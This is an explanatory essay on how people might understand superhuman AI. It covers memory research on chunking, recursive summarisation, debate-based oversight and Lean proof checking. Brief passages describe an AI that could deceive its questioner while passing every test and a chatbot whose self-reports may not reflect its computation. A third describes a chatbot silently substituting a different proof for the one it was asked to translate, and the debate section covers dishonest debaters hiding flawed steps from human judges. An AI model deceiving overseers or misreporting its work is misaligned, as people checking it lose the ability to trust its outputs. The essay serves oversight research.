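# Can better interfaces help people understand superhuman AI? Chunking, visualisation and brain-computer interfaces

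## What it would mean to understand a system more capable than oneself

Even when an artificial intelligence (AI) system can outperform every person at a task, people may still have to make decisions about it, such as whether to believe its answer or let it act alone. Researchers have proposed several aids for making these decisions, from old techniques such as splitting a long text into sections to new ones such as implants that connect a brain to a computer. How much any of them could help depends on what "understanding" means and whether the decision requires it.

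Five physicists had to make a decision of this kind in the autumn of 2026. On 26 October OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced that one of its unreleased models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a piece of mathematics. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces and trust it because its predictions match experiment, but mathematicians wanted a proof that it is consistent without any approximations. The written proof was 1,147 pages long and came with about a million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, though they said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

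Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question is whether OpenAI's model proved the theorem that OpenAI announced. The committee answered it by comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, as Douglas and colleagues had set out in an earlier statement. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the object constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

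Peter Woit (2026), in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, rejects OpenAI's description of the result, though he does not dispute any step in the proof. He points out that the official statement of the problem excludes a weak form of existence proof unless its author also establishes further properties of the theory, and he holds that OpenAI's proof has this weak form. He repeated the criticism in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), after the committee released the full manuscript.

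### What "superhuman" means in late 2026

"Superhuman" has a definite meaning only within a particular domain. In chess and Go it means that no person can expect to beat the best programs. In mathematics it means, more narrowly, that AI systems have proved statements that had defeated specialists for decades. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that work in parallel and exchange messages) finished such a proof on 5 September 2026, after 88 hours. The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and was one of six Millennium Prize Problems still unsolved, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On 26 October,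 along with the Yang–Mills result, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about rotating a needle in as little space as possible, for any number of dimensions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians had previously proved it only up to three dimensions.

These systems make mistakes, and they build on earlier work. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that three have since been withdrawn because of a sign error. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Being good at finding proofs also doesn't make a system good at explaining them. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been getting close to solving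 the Navier–Stokes problem himself, called OpenAI's manuscript "a terribly written paper" in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). None of these results shows whether the same models outdo people in medicine or law.

### Predicting, explaining, checking and steering

Understanding a system can mean being able to predict what it will do, explain why it does it, check what it produces, or steer it towards a goal. A person can have one of these abilities without the others, though people often treat them as the same thing.

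Prediction and explanation come apart in a thought experiment that Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, use to ask what machines understand. It serves equally well for people. Imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a finite table of past observations and gets 83% of the test questions right. The other computes the distance from Newton's laws as

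d = ½ × g × t²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. It ignores air friction, and so gets only 76% right. By score alone the table wins. But suppose someone asks about a fall on the Moon. A person with the equation changes g and has an answer; a person with the table has nothing to look up. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher James Woodward, who ties understanding to the ability to answer the question "What if things had been different?" In that spirit, to understand a system is to be able to say why it does what it does and to predict what it would do if something changed. Extrapolating from its past record is a lesser skill, though often a useful one.

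Checking means establishing that a result or step is correct, and it can be possible even when explanation fails. NPR found that few mathematicians think the Navier–Stokes proof is wrong, because the Lean code compiles. But James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or show how one idea leads to another. A reader who knew those things could say which assumptions the argument needs and what would happen without them.

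Even checking requires some understanding, because a person has to know what the computer has checked. Xena gives a small example. Two lines of Lean state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. A mathematician who knows Lean sees the mistake at once. It is much harder to be sure that the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, has been stated correctly, because one attempt to write down just the statement needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Lean's trusted library. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the main theorem of the paper.

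The code can also differ from the prose argument it is meant to verify. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the chatbot to translate this argument into Lean. It returned a correct proof that used the right factorisation, so the code compiled even though the original argument was wrong.

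They also found mismatches in the Navier–Stokes material. One estimate in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The corresponding Lean theorem requires five, and proves its weaker bound in a different way. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Still, the proof that mathematicians are struggling to read is not exactly the one that the computer checked.

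A person can steer an AI system without fully understanding its work. OpenAI describes how its researchers assigned different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. When another group settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Later they used another AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group, and shared these among the groups. The researchers could direct the agents effectively in these ways without following the final argument. But a person who steers by results can correct only the faults that show up in them.

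### Complete understanding and understanding enough for a purpose

Chen and colleagues also start from the common-sense view that understanding comes in degrees, and that the better someone understands a thing, the more they see of how its parts depend on one another. Complete understanding would mean being able to answer every what-if question about a system. Hardly anyone understands even a car that well. A driver who knows that brakes grip less well in the wet, and leaves a longer gap in the rain, understands brakes well enough to drive but not to design them.

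Whether an account is sufficient therefore depends on its purpose. The proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. It has so far contributed very little to the new toolkit for complicated flows that Buckmaster hopes for, which might improve models of turbulence. A sufficient account also doesn't have to be true in every detail. The falling-body equation ignores air resistance, but it teaches people more about falling than the table does. Philosophers disagree about whether such idealisations help because of what they leave out or in spite of it, but scientists rely on them either way.

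In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers make a good case that people could get by without looking inside AI systems. They observe that nobody inspects the 100 billion or so neurons in another person's brain, yet people explain and predict one another well enough to sustain complex societies. People do this by asking for reasons, varying the assumptions and noticing contradictions, and the article proposes treating AI systems the same way. This may well be enough for everyday trust. But Chater and Myers concede that a system might pass every such test and still be unreliable, or be actively deceiving its questioner, and that a chatbot's account of its own reasoning may not reliably reflect the computation behind its answer. Conversation therefore looks insufficient for ruling out deception, and the internal workings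 matter for that purpose.

### What a neural network computes

Those workings are simple in their parts. A neural network is a long series of arithmetical steps, grouped into layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. A unit in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, which sets how strongly that number counts, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative total with zero. For a whole layer of this basic kind one can write

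h = max(0, Wx + b),

where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights, b a list of constants and h the outgoing list. Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training procedure adjusts them in small steps, over a huge number of examples, until the outputs improve. After training the weights usually stay fixed, while the list h, the layer's activation, is different for every input.

The difficulty is scale. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights in 96 layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it passes a list of 12,288 numbers from layer to layer. Even if one counts only this list after each layer, there are about 1.2 million numbers per token and over a billion for a thousand-token prompt.

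Two numbers specify a point on a map and three specify a point in a room. Similarly, an activation made up of 12,288 numbers can be thought of as a point in a space with 12,288 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the ordinary formulas for distances and angles still work in it. It is sometimes called "hyperdimensional", which here means only that it has very many dimensions.

Researchers interpret this space by looking for features, which are directions they can tie to a recognisable property of the input or output, such as the text being in French. The further the activation lies along a feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is active. People usually can't read a network unit by unit, because a network can store more features than it has units, so most features don't have a unit of their own. This is called superposition.

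Suppose, for example, that a layer with two units has to record three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying the activation by a feature's direction, number by number, and adding the products gives the reading for that feature. If only the first feature is active, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5, and a rule that turns negative numbers into zero removes this interference. If the first two are active together, each has a reading of 0.5, which is weaker but still legible. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and the layer records nothing. The arrangement therefore works well as long as features seldom occur together. But it makes the layer harder for a person to read, because an observer who watched only the first unit would see it respond to three unrelated things.

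Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, observed this in very small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They made networks pass five features through two dimensions. A network kept only the two most important features when all five were nearly always present, but it kept all five when they were rare, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. In a space of 12,288 dimensions, two directions picked at random will usually lie within about one degree of a right angle, so a very large number of features can share the space with little interference. The idea that features are directions is still a working hypothesis, and some properties seem to need more than one direction each.

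### Three proposed aids

Nobody has to deal with those numbers unaided. Chen and colleagues note that one can ask what a person understands with pencil and paper, or what a whole scientific community understands, even if no single member understands all of it. The following sections examine aids that extend a person's abilities in a similar way, each addressing a different human limit.

Chunking and decomposition are meant to relieve working memory, which holds only a handful of items while a person thinks. Chunking means learning to treat a group of items as one, and decomposition means dividing a task, text or proof into parts that people can handle separately. Visual and interactive layers address people's inability to picture more than three dimensions or take in long lists of numbers. For example, a bowling ball beside a peppercorn conveys the relative sizes of the Sun and the Earth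 better than the ratio of their volumes, 1,300,000, does. Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or stimulate it to exchange information with a computer, are meant to get around the slow pace at which people take in and give out information through their senses and muscles.

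## Chunking: what memory experiments show it can and cannot do

Psychologists usually measure working memory with lists. An experimenter reads out random digits at about one per second, and the listener tries to repeat them in order. Most adults can repeat about seven. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) made this figure famous, but Miller didn't treat it as a law of the mind. People could also tell apart about six musical pitches and count five or six dots at a glance, and he suspected that the similarity of these numbers was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

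### From seven items to about four

Miller's more useful finding was that memory is limited by the number of items, not the amount of information they carry. In an experiment that Miller describes, people remembered about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) and about five words picked from a list of 1,000. A binary digit carries one bit, enough to settle one yes-or-no question, and each word carries about 10 bits, so the words carried more than five times as much information as the digits. If the limit were instead the 23 or so bits in seven random decimal digits (about 3.3 bits each), people should have been able to remember 23 binary digits but only two or three words. Miller called the items that count towards the limit "chunks".

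What counts as one chunk depends on what a person already knows. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) illustrates this with the letters "fbicbsibmirs". Someone who has never lived in the United States may see 12 separate letters, while someone who notices the FBI, CBS (a broadcaster), IBM (a computer company) and the IRS (the tax office) has only four things to remember. Cowan defines a chunk as a group of items that have strong associations with one another and much weaker ones with whatever else the person is holding in mind.

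Cowan also argues that the true limit is three to five chunks, with an average of about four. He points out that people taking the digit test can rehearse the list silently or combine neighbouring digits into groups, as many do with a telephone number. A span of seven may therefore reflect three or four groups. To measure the store by itself, Cowan looked for experiments that make rehearsal and grouping difficult. Some experimenters flashed up more items than anyone could rehearse in the time available. Others drew people's attention away from a spoken list while it was playing, or had them keep repeating one word as the items appeared. The estimates from these methods cluster around four.

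Few researchers had measured chunks directly, which Cowan acknowledges is a weakness in this evidence. He had to infer from the design of an experiment that people were not grouping the items, and he took the agreement among the results as support for that inference. Some psychologists instead explain the limit by the time that passes before recall, and others doubt that short-term memory is a separate store. This dispute matters less for designing an explanation of an AI system than for theories of memory, because on any of these views, a reader cannot keep dozens of unrelated new items in mind.

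### Making each chunk carry more

If the number of chunks is fixed, people can remember more by putting more information into each one, which Miller called recoding. His example is someone learning telegraph code, who at first hears each dot and dash separately, then letters, and later words and whole phrases.

The psychologist Sidney Smith tested recoding with binary digits. Most people cannot repeat a sequence of 18 digits such as 101000100111001110. Split into threes, it becomes 101 000 100 111 001 110. There are only eight possible groups of three, so each can be replaced with a digit from 0 to 7, which gives 5 0 4 7 1 6. A person who knows the code can remember those six digits and translate them back.

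Smith first measured the memory spans of 20 people, which were nine for binary digits and seven for digits from 0 to 7. He then taught them to recode binary digits in groups of two, three, four or five, with five people learning each scheme. After five or ten minutes of study, every scheme increased their spans for binary digits, but by less than Smith and Miller had expected. They concluded that the recoding has to be nearly automatic, because a person who stops to work out one group misses part of the next.

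So Smith drilled himself for much longer. He could remember 12 digits from 0 to 7, which is unusual, and with practice he could repeat 24 binary digits by recoding them in pairs and 36 by recoding them in threes. Groups of four or five took him only to about 40, probably because the numbers standing for them ran up to 15 or 31. Many of those numbers have two digits, so larger groups hardly reduced how many digits he had to remember. Recoding had roughly quadrupled the usual span for binary digits, but Smith was still remembering about a dozen ordinary digits.

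### Chess masters and a runner

Smith's code was arbitrary, but experts acquire more meaningful chunks over years of practice, as William Chase and Herbert Simon showed in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner a position for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory on an empty board. When the position came from the middle of a real game, with about two dozen pieces, the master placed around 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the beginner.

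The master therefore didn't have a better general memory for objects on a board. Chase and Simon proposed that he recognised familiar configurations, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each as a unit. He put down related pieces in quick bursts with longer pauses in between, which supported this. Three players are a very small sample, and the result for random positions later needed correcting. Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled similar experiments in *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill* (1996) and found that strong players have a small but reliable advantage even with random positions. Chunking can explain this advantage, because some familiar patterns turn up by chance in a random arrangement and a master knows far more patterns.

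In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon tracked such a skill from the beginning. A student known as SF, who started with an ordinary span of seven digits, practised for about an hour at a time, several days a week, for more than a year and a half. The experimenters read him one digit per second. If he repeated a list correctly, the next was one digit longer, and otherwise it was one digit shorter. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79 digits.

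SF was a keen runner who knew many race times. He heard 3, 4, 9, 2 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile at that time. When a group made no sense as a time, he often turned it into an age. He arranged these small groups into larger ones so that he knew where to find each one when he recalled the list. Yet the small groups rarely contained more than three or four digits. When the experimenters switched from digits to letters after three months of practice, his span fell back to about six.

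Both cases suggest that a chunk works rather like a reference to something in long-term memory. SF held "a near-record mile" in mind, and his knowledge of running supplied the digits. This explains why chunking can so greatly increase how much people recall, since long-term memory has no comparable limit. It also explains why people must first acquire the relevant knowledge, and why chunking helps only with material that fits that knowledge.

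Chunking the raw numbers inside a neural network in this way would be hopeless. SF needed 230 hours of practice to recall 79 digits, whereas a single activation in GPT-3 has 12,288 numbers, and a person who memorised them would still not know what they meant. A feature for French text is a much better candidate, because the reader already knows what French is. But a machine-only concept, a regularity that the system uses and people don't yet know about, matches nothing in the reader's memory. Somebody has to learn it first, as chess and Go players try to do when they study the moves of superhuman programs.

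### The number of variables a person can relate

Chunking also has a limit that practice may not remove. Someone who treats several things as one temporarily loses track of how each one connects to everything else. This does no harm when they are remembering a list, but when they are reasoning, those connections may be what they need to understand.

*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) tested how many interacting variables people can deal with. Variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. The participants were 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading statistical results. They looked at bar graphs of interactions in made-up data about everyday topics, and had to choose the wording that correctly described each graph.

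One of the topics was cakes. People might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference might be stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes, which is an interaction between two variables. If the difference between carrot and chocolate is greater when the cakes have icing, the interaction is three-way. If the effect of icing on that difference also changes at weekends, the interaction is four-way. In a statement from the University of Queensland (2005), Halford described four-way interactions as "relations between relations between relations between pairs".

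A graph with more variables also needs more bars and more words, which could themselves make it harder to understand. Halford and colleagues therefore compared each four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems, matching the amount of text and number of bars as closely as they could. Accuracy and speed still fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. Participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables is about the most that people can process together.

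A worked example shows when chunking can help with four variables. Suppose that a bakery's daily sales are

S = 100 + 10f + 20c + 30i + 40w,

where f is 1 if the cakes are fresh and 0 if not, and c, i and w record in the same way whether they are chocolate, whether they have icing and whether it is a weekend. A person can work out that freshness and chocolate together add 30, and forget how that number arose. Icing and the weekend add 70, and the total is 200. Each pair has become one chunk, and nothing is lost because each factor has the same effect whatever the others do.

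Suppose instead that the bakery sells 110 cakes when an even number of the four conditions hold and 90 when an odd number do. For chocolate cakes at the weekend, freshness raises sales by 20 if the cakes are iced and lowers them by 20 if they aren't. Averaging over fresh and frozen cakes gives sales of exactly 100 for every combination of the other three variables, and the same happens if chocolate, icing or the weekend is left out instead. So an analyst who studied the variables two or three at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

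This rule has a shortcut. Someone who knows it can check whether the first two conditions agree, whether the last two agree, and then whether those two answers are the same. But finding the shortcut requires seeing how all four variables fit together, and most rules don't have one. There are 65,536 possible yes-or-no rules for four yes-or-no variables. In more than four fifths of them, replacing any two variables with a single yes-or-no answer makes the rule give the wrong result in at least one case.

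The figure of four variables comes from one kind of problem and a small group of participants. They were familiar with such data but hadn't spent hundreds of hours on these graphs, as SF had on digits, so practice might raise the figure somewhat. Dividing the work among several people also helps, as do pencil and paper, which let a person work through the cases one at a time. A person can correctly apply a rule with ten variables this way, but the experiment tested whether someone could take in the whole pattern and say what it was.

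This limit's closeness to Cowan's may not be a coincidence. *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (Halford, Cowan and Andrews, 2007) proposes that remembering and reasoning have related limits, one on the number of items a person can keep active and the other on the number of relationships among them. An experiment on lists of words gives some indirect support. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) reports that people made more errors as the lists grew longer, mostly by giving a different word from the same list and very rarely by choosing one that had not been on it. People still knew which words they had seen but lost track of which word belonged where. Anyone trying to follow how several variables affect an output needs to keep track of this kind of link.

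People who run into the limit may not notice. In the University of Queensland statement, Halford warned that workers might simplify a task, leave out some relevant factors and so make the wrong decision. He thought this was most likely under time pressure or in unusual combinations of circumstances. Similarly, someone overseeing an AI system could understand three variables clearly and mistake that for understanding the whole system.

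### New concepts in explanations of a model's decisions

Designers of explanations often try to save readers effort by introducing a new concept and reusing it. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested how much effort such concepts require of readers. They hand-wrote sets of rules, like those a machine-learning system might produce, about which foods or medicines would suit an imaginary alien. A rule might be that in certain weather and a certain mood, the alien wants vegetables or spices. Because the aliens were fictional, participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

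Lage and colleagues recruited participants online and asked them three types of question. Participants predicted what the system would recommend, checked a recommendation against the rules, or decided whether a recommendation would still be right if one of the observations changed. The rules stayed on the screen throughout, so participants didn't have to memorise them.

Lage and colleagues use "cognitive chunk" for a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. Each explanation contained one, three or five chunks. In some versions they named and defined each chunk on its own line and used the name in the rules, and in others they wrote out the full combination every time. Other participants saw rule sets that varied in length or in how often they repeated the same condition. The table gives Lage and colleagues' estimates of the extra time people took to reach a correct answer.

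| Change to the explanation | Medicines: extra seconds | Recipes: extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out in the rules | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more line of rules | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The effects in the first two rows were statistically significant for both medicines and recipes, while those in the last row were significant for neither. A new concept added about as much time as five or six more lines of rules. People also rated explanations with more concepts as harder to use. But part of the six seconds comes from the study's design. Participants needed every concept to reach the answer, so each new one added a step of reasoning as well as something to learn.

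The number of concepts had no significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer over harder explanations. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy was much lower. The selection of participants may also have hidden some errors. Of the 300 people who signed up for the two experiments on concepts, 117 remained in the analysis, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. Even those who passed were less accurate on the question that comes closest to testing understanding, whether a change in the observations would alter the answer, than on the question of what the system would recommend.

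Lage and colleagues expected names to help, and were surprised when they slowed people down. They suggest that a reader needs to check only one long line when the concept is written out, but two lines when it has a name. The work on memory points to another likely reason. SF's race times saved him effort because he had known them for years. The names in these rules referred to nothing the participants knew, and every question was about a different alien, so participants had little chance to learn the names well enough to use them as chunks, as the explanation's author could. Lage and colleagues leave open whether the result would change once people had become familiar with the concepts.

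## Splitting long books and proofs into parts a person can check

Decomposition doesn't require the months of practice that chunking does, because each person handles only a part small enough to understand as a whole, such as a page of a novel or one step of a proof. The main difficulty is combining the results. OpenAI tried the method on novels in 2021, and in the autumn of 2026 mathematicians had to rely on it for proofs that nobody could read from end to end.

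### Building a summary out of summaries

To judge a summary of a novel, a person normally has to read the novel first. That takes many hours, which is far too slow for training a language model on thousands of human judgements. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided this problem by giving both the model and its human teachers only small parts of the task.

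A program cut the book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries in order, cut that text into passages and had the model summarise those. It repeated this until one short summary of the whole book was left. With each passage, the program also gave the model summaries of the earlier text, so that it could keep track of the characters and the plot.

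The human teachers worked on the same small tasks. They wrote sample summaries, which the model learned to imitate, and then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. A second model learned to predict which summary people would prefer, and OpenAI used its predictions as a score to train GPT-3 further. To judge a summary of summaries, a person read the summaries it was based on rather than the book.

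Wu and colleagues did need people who had read the books to judge the final summaries. They chose 40 popular books from 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, roughly the average for human-written summaries, and about 15% scored 5, but most scored lower. The summaries still held a good deal of information, since a program given only the summaries got competitive scores on a standard test of questions about books and film scripts.

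Wu and colleagues found that the summaries often read like lists of events. The model left out important details and tended to lose the wider context a reader would need to see why an event mattered. Some of these faults came from the limits of GPT-3, but the procedure would cause problems even for a perfect summariser.

Suppose that a book has 100,000 words, that the program cuts it into 600-word pieces, and that each round shortens the text tenfold.

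| Round | Words at the start | Pieces | Words at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 167 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 17 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2 | 100 |

The whole job takes 186 short summaries, and a person could check any of them in a few minutes. If a sentence in the final summary looks odd, the person can trace it down the tree to the passage it came from.

Suppose that on page 40 a housekeeper remarks that the hall clock has stopped, and on page 240 a guest says he heard it strike eleven. Together the two remarks prove that the guest is lying. At 300 words a page, they are 60,000 words, or 100 pieces, apart. The summariser has to cut nine words in ten from the housekeeper's piece, and the clock has no bearing on anything else there, so a sensible summariser leaves it out. Even if the summary kept the clock, the two remarks would still be in different groups of pieces in the second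 round and in different halves of the book in the third. They would first appear together in the final 100 words, which contain on average about half a word for each original piece.

Showing the model its earlier summaries doesn't help, because they no longer mention the clock by the time the guest speaks. A person who checked all 186 steps would find nothing wrong, since each summary is a fair account of the text it shortens. The summaries lose the relation between two parts of the book, much as someone who studies variables a few at a time misses the interactions between them. A more flexible procedure could search the book again for clocks, but only if someone thought to ask about them.

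This problem has mostly gone away for models. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, and since 2024 some models have been able to take in a million tokens at once, so they can read both clues together. They may still fail to connect them. In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Marzena Karpinska and colleagues gave models whole novels along with pairs of claims about them, one true and one false. The best model of that year judged both claims correctly in 56% of pairs, while people who had read the books managed about 97% on a sample. Models have improved a great deal since then.

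The change is less clearly good for a person who hasn't read the book. A model that reads the whole book at once will probably write a better summary, but it leaves no tree of small steps that the person could use to check it.

### Factored cognition and the fault that nobody can find

Wu and colleagues used novels mainly to test how people might supervise AI systems on work too big to judge directly. The general hope behind such projects is that people could solve a hard problem by splitting it into small, mostly independent questions, each of which someone could answer without knowing about the rest. Ought, a research organisation, called this factored cognition. If this works for most problems, a person who can judge only a few minutes' work at a time could still vouch for a very large piece of work, given enough helpers.

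Even checking 186 summaries is tedious, and a longer task might have millions of parts. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to avoid looking at most of them. In one version, an AI system, A, breaks its answer into subclaims. Another, B, picks a subclaim it considers false, and A breaks that one up in turn. They repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge. If A's answer is wrong, at least one subclaim at every level must be wrong, so a capable B should be able to lead the person to a plain mistake.

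In 2020, AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described how debate between two AI systems can go wrong. One of the two systems may be able to build an argument in which one subclaim is false but neither system can work out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates it with the question of whether a number is prime.

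Suppose x is the product of two primes with 300 digits each, and A claims x is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so A divides the numbers from 2 to √x into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor of x. Of these subclaims, 999 are true. B knows that A is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But no known method lets an ordinary computer find factors this large, so B can only guess which range to challenge, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If B guesses wrong, the person watches A defend a true claim.

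The person can't tell an argument with a well-hidden mistake from one with no mistake. If they believe B whenever B insists that there is a mistake somewhere, B can defeat any honest argument that is long enough. If they side with A whenever B fails to point to the mistake, A can win with false arguments like the one about x.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* responds by changing B's task. B now gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one, and A has to show that some of these estimates are too high or too low. In the example, B can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Over 1,000 ranges, that means expecting one factor, which fits B's position that x isn't prime. To prove an estimate wrong, A would have to identify the range that contains the factor. It can't do this any better than B can, so hiding the fault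 no longer helps it.

The result is a theorem that assumes the two systems have roughly equal computing power. Otherwise, A could secretly factorise x and beat B's estimates. The theorem also assumes that a person can reliably judge the smallest subclaims, and that the true answer has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small errors in the probabilities of its parts.

This last assumption is hard to meet. Suppose that x is prime and A honestly argues range by range. B can again assign a probability of 99.9% to every subclaim. Each estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, but together they suggest that x has a factor. If the 1,000 subclaims were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A therefore needs a different argument with far fewer steps, which mathematicians have for prime numbers. Nobody knows how often such arguments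 exist for the questions people will want to ask AI systems, and the theorem is not evidence of how real systems or human judges would behave.

### From referees to proof checkers

One false step can ruin a mathematical proof, so people who want to be sure a proof is correct have to check every step. For some proofs, this is more than people can do.

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Much of the proof consisted of computer calculations. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees for *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and could only say they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check the whole argument, a project that ran from 2003 to 2014. In *What mathematicians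 should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) puts the effort at about 20 years of human work and the length at about 500,000 lines.

Lean, the most popular language mathematicians now use for this, treats a statement as a specification and a proof as an object that meets it. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for example, one writes a function that takes a pair, a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns it in reverse order. A small program called the kernel checks that each half of the new pair proves the right statement. Longer proofs consist of many such steps. People and AI systems write in a more convenient shorthand, which a much larger program translates into these steps. Mistakes in that program do no harm because the kernel checks its output.

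A mistake in the kernel itself would matter, and Lean has had one, as Xena notes. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

This removes the difficulty that B faced in the debate about x, where B could lead the person down only one branch of the argument. The kernel checks every branch, so if it works, it cannot miss a false step.

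A person still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it relies on. This takes less reading if the definitions are already in Mathlib, Lean's trusted library. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who writes Xena, had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He regards the proof itself as the strongest evidence that they are right, presumably because an error in one of them would probably have made the theorem false.

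When people formalise a proof together, they often begin with a blueprint, a document that divides the argument into definitions and lemmas (intermediate results) and states each in ordinary mathematical language. It includes a diagram of which ones depend on which, with colours marking the lemmas already proved in Lean. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, organised the formalisation of a new theorem in combinatorics this way in 2023, and volunteers finished it in about three weeks. A volunteer could prove one lemma while knowing little more than its statement and those of the lemmas it used.

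The blueprint also gives readers a route through the argument, because people chose the lemmas and thought each one worth stating. An AI system that generates Lean code directly doesn't need a blueprint. Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days, according to Hales. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory, and he could not confirm that it compiled until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

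### The October manuscripts and the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 tested how far mathematicians could get with such proofs in bulk. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and it grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a typical result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families.

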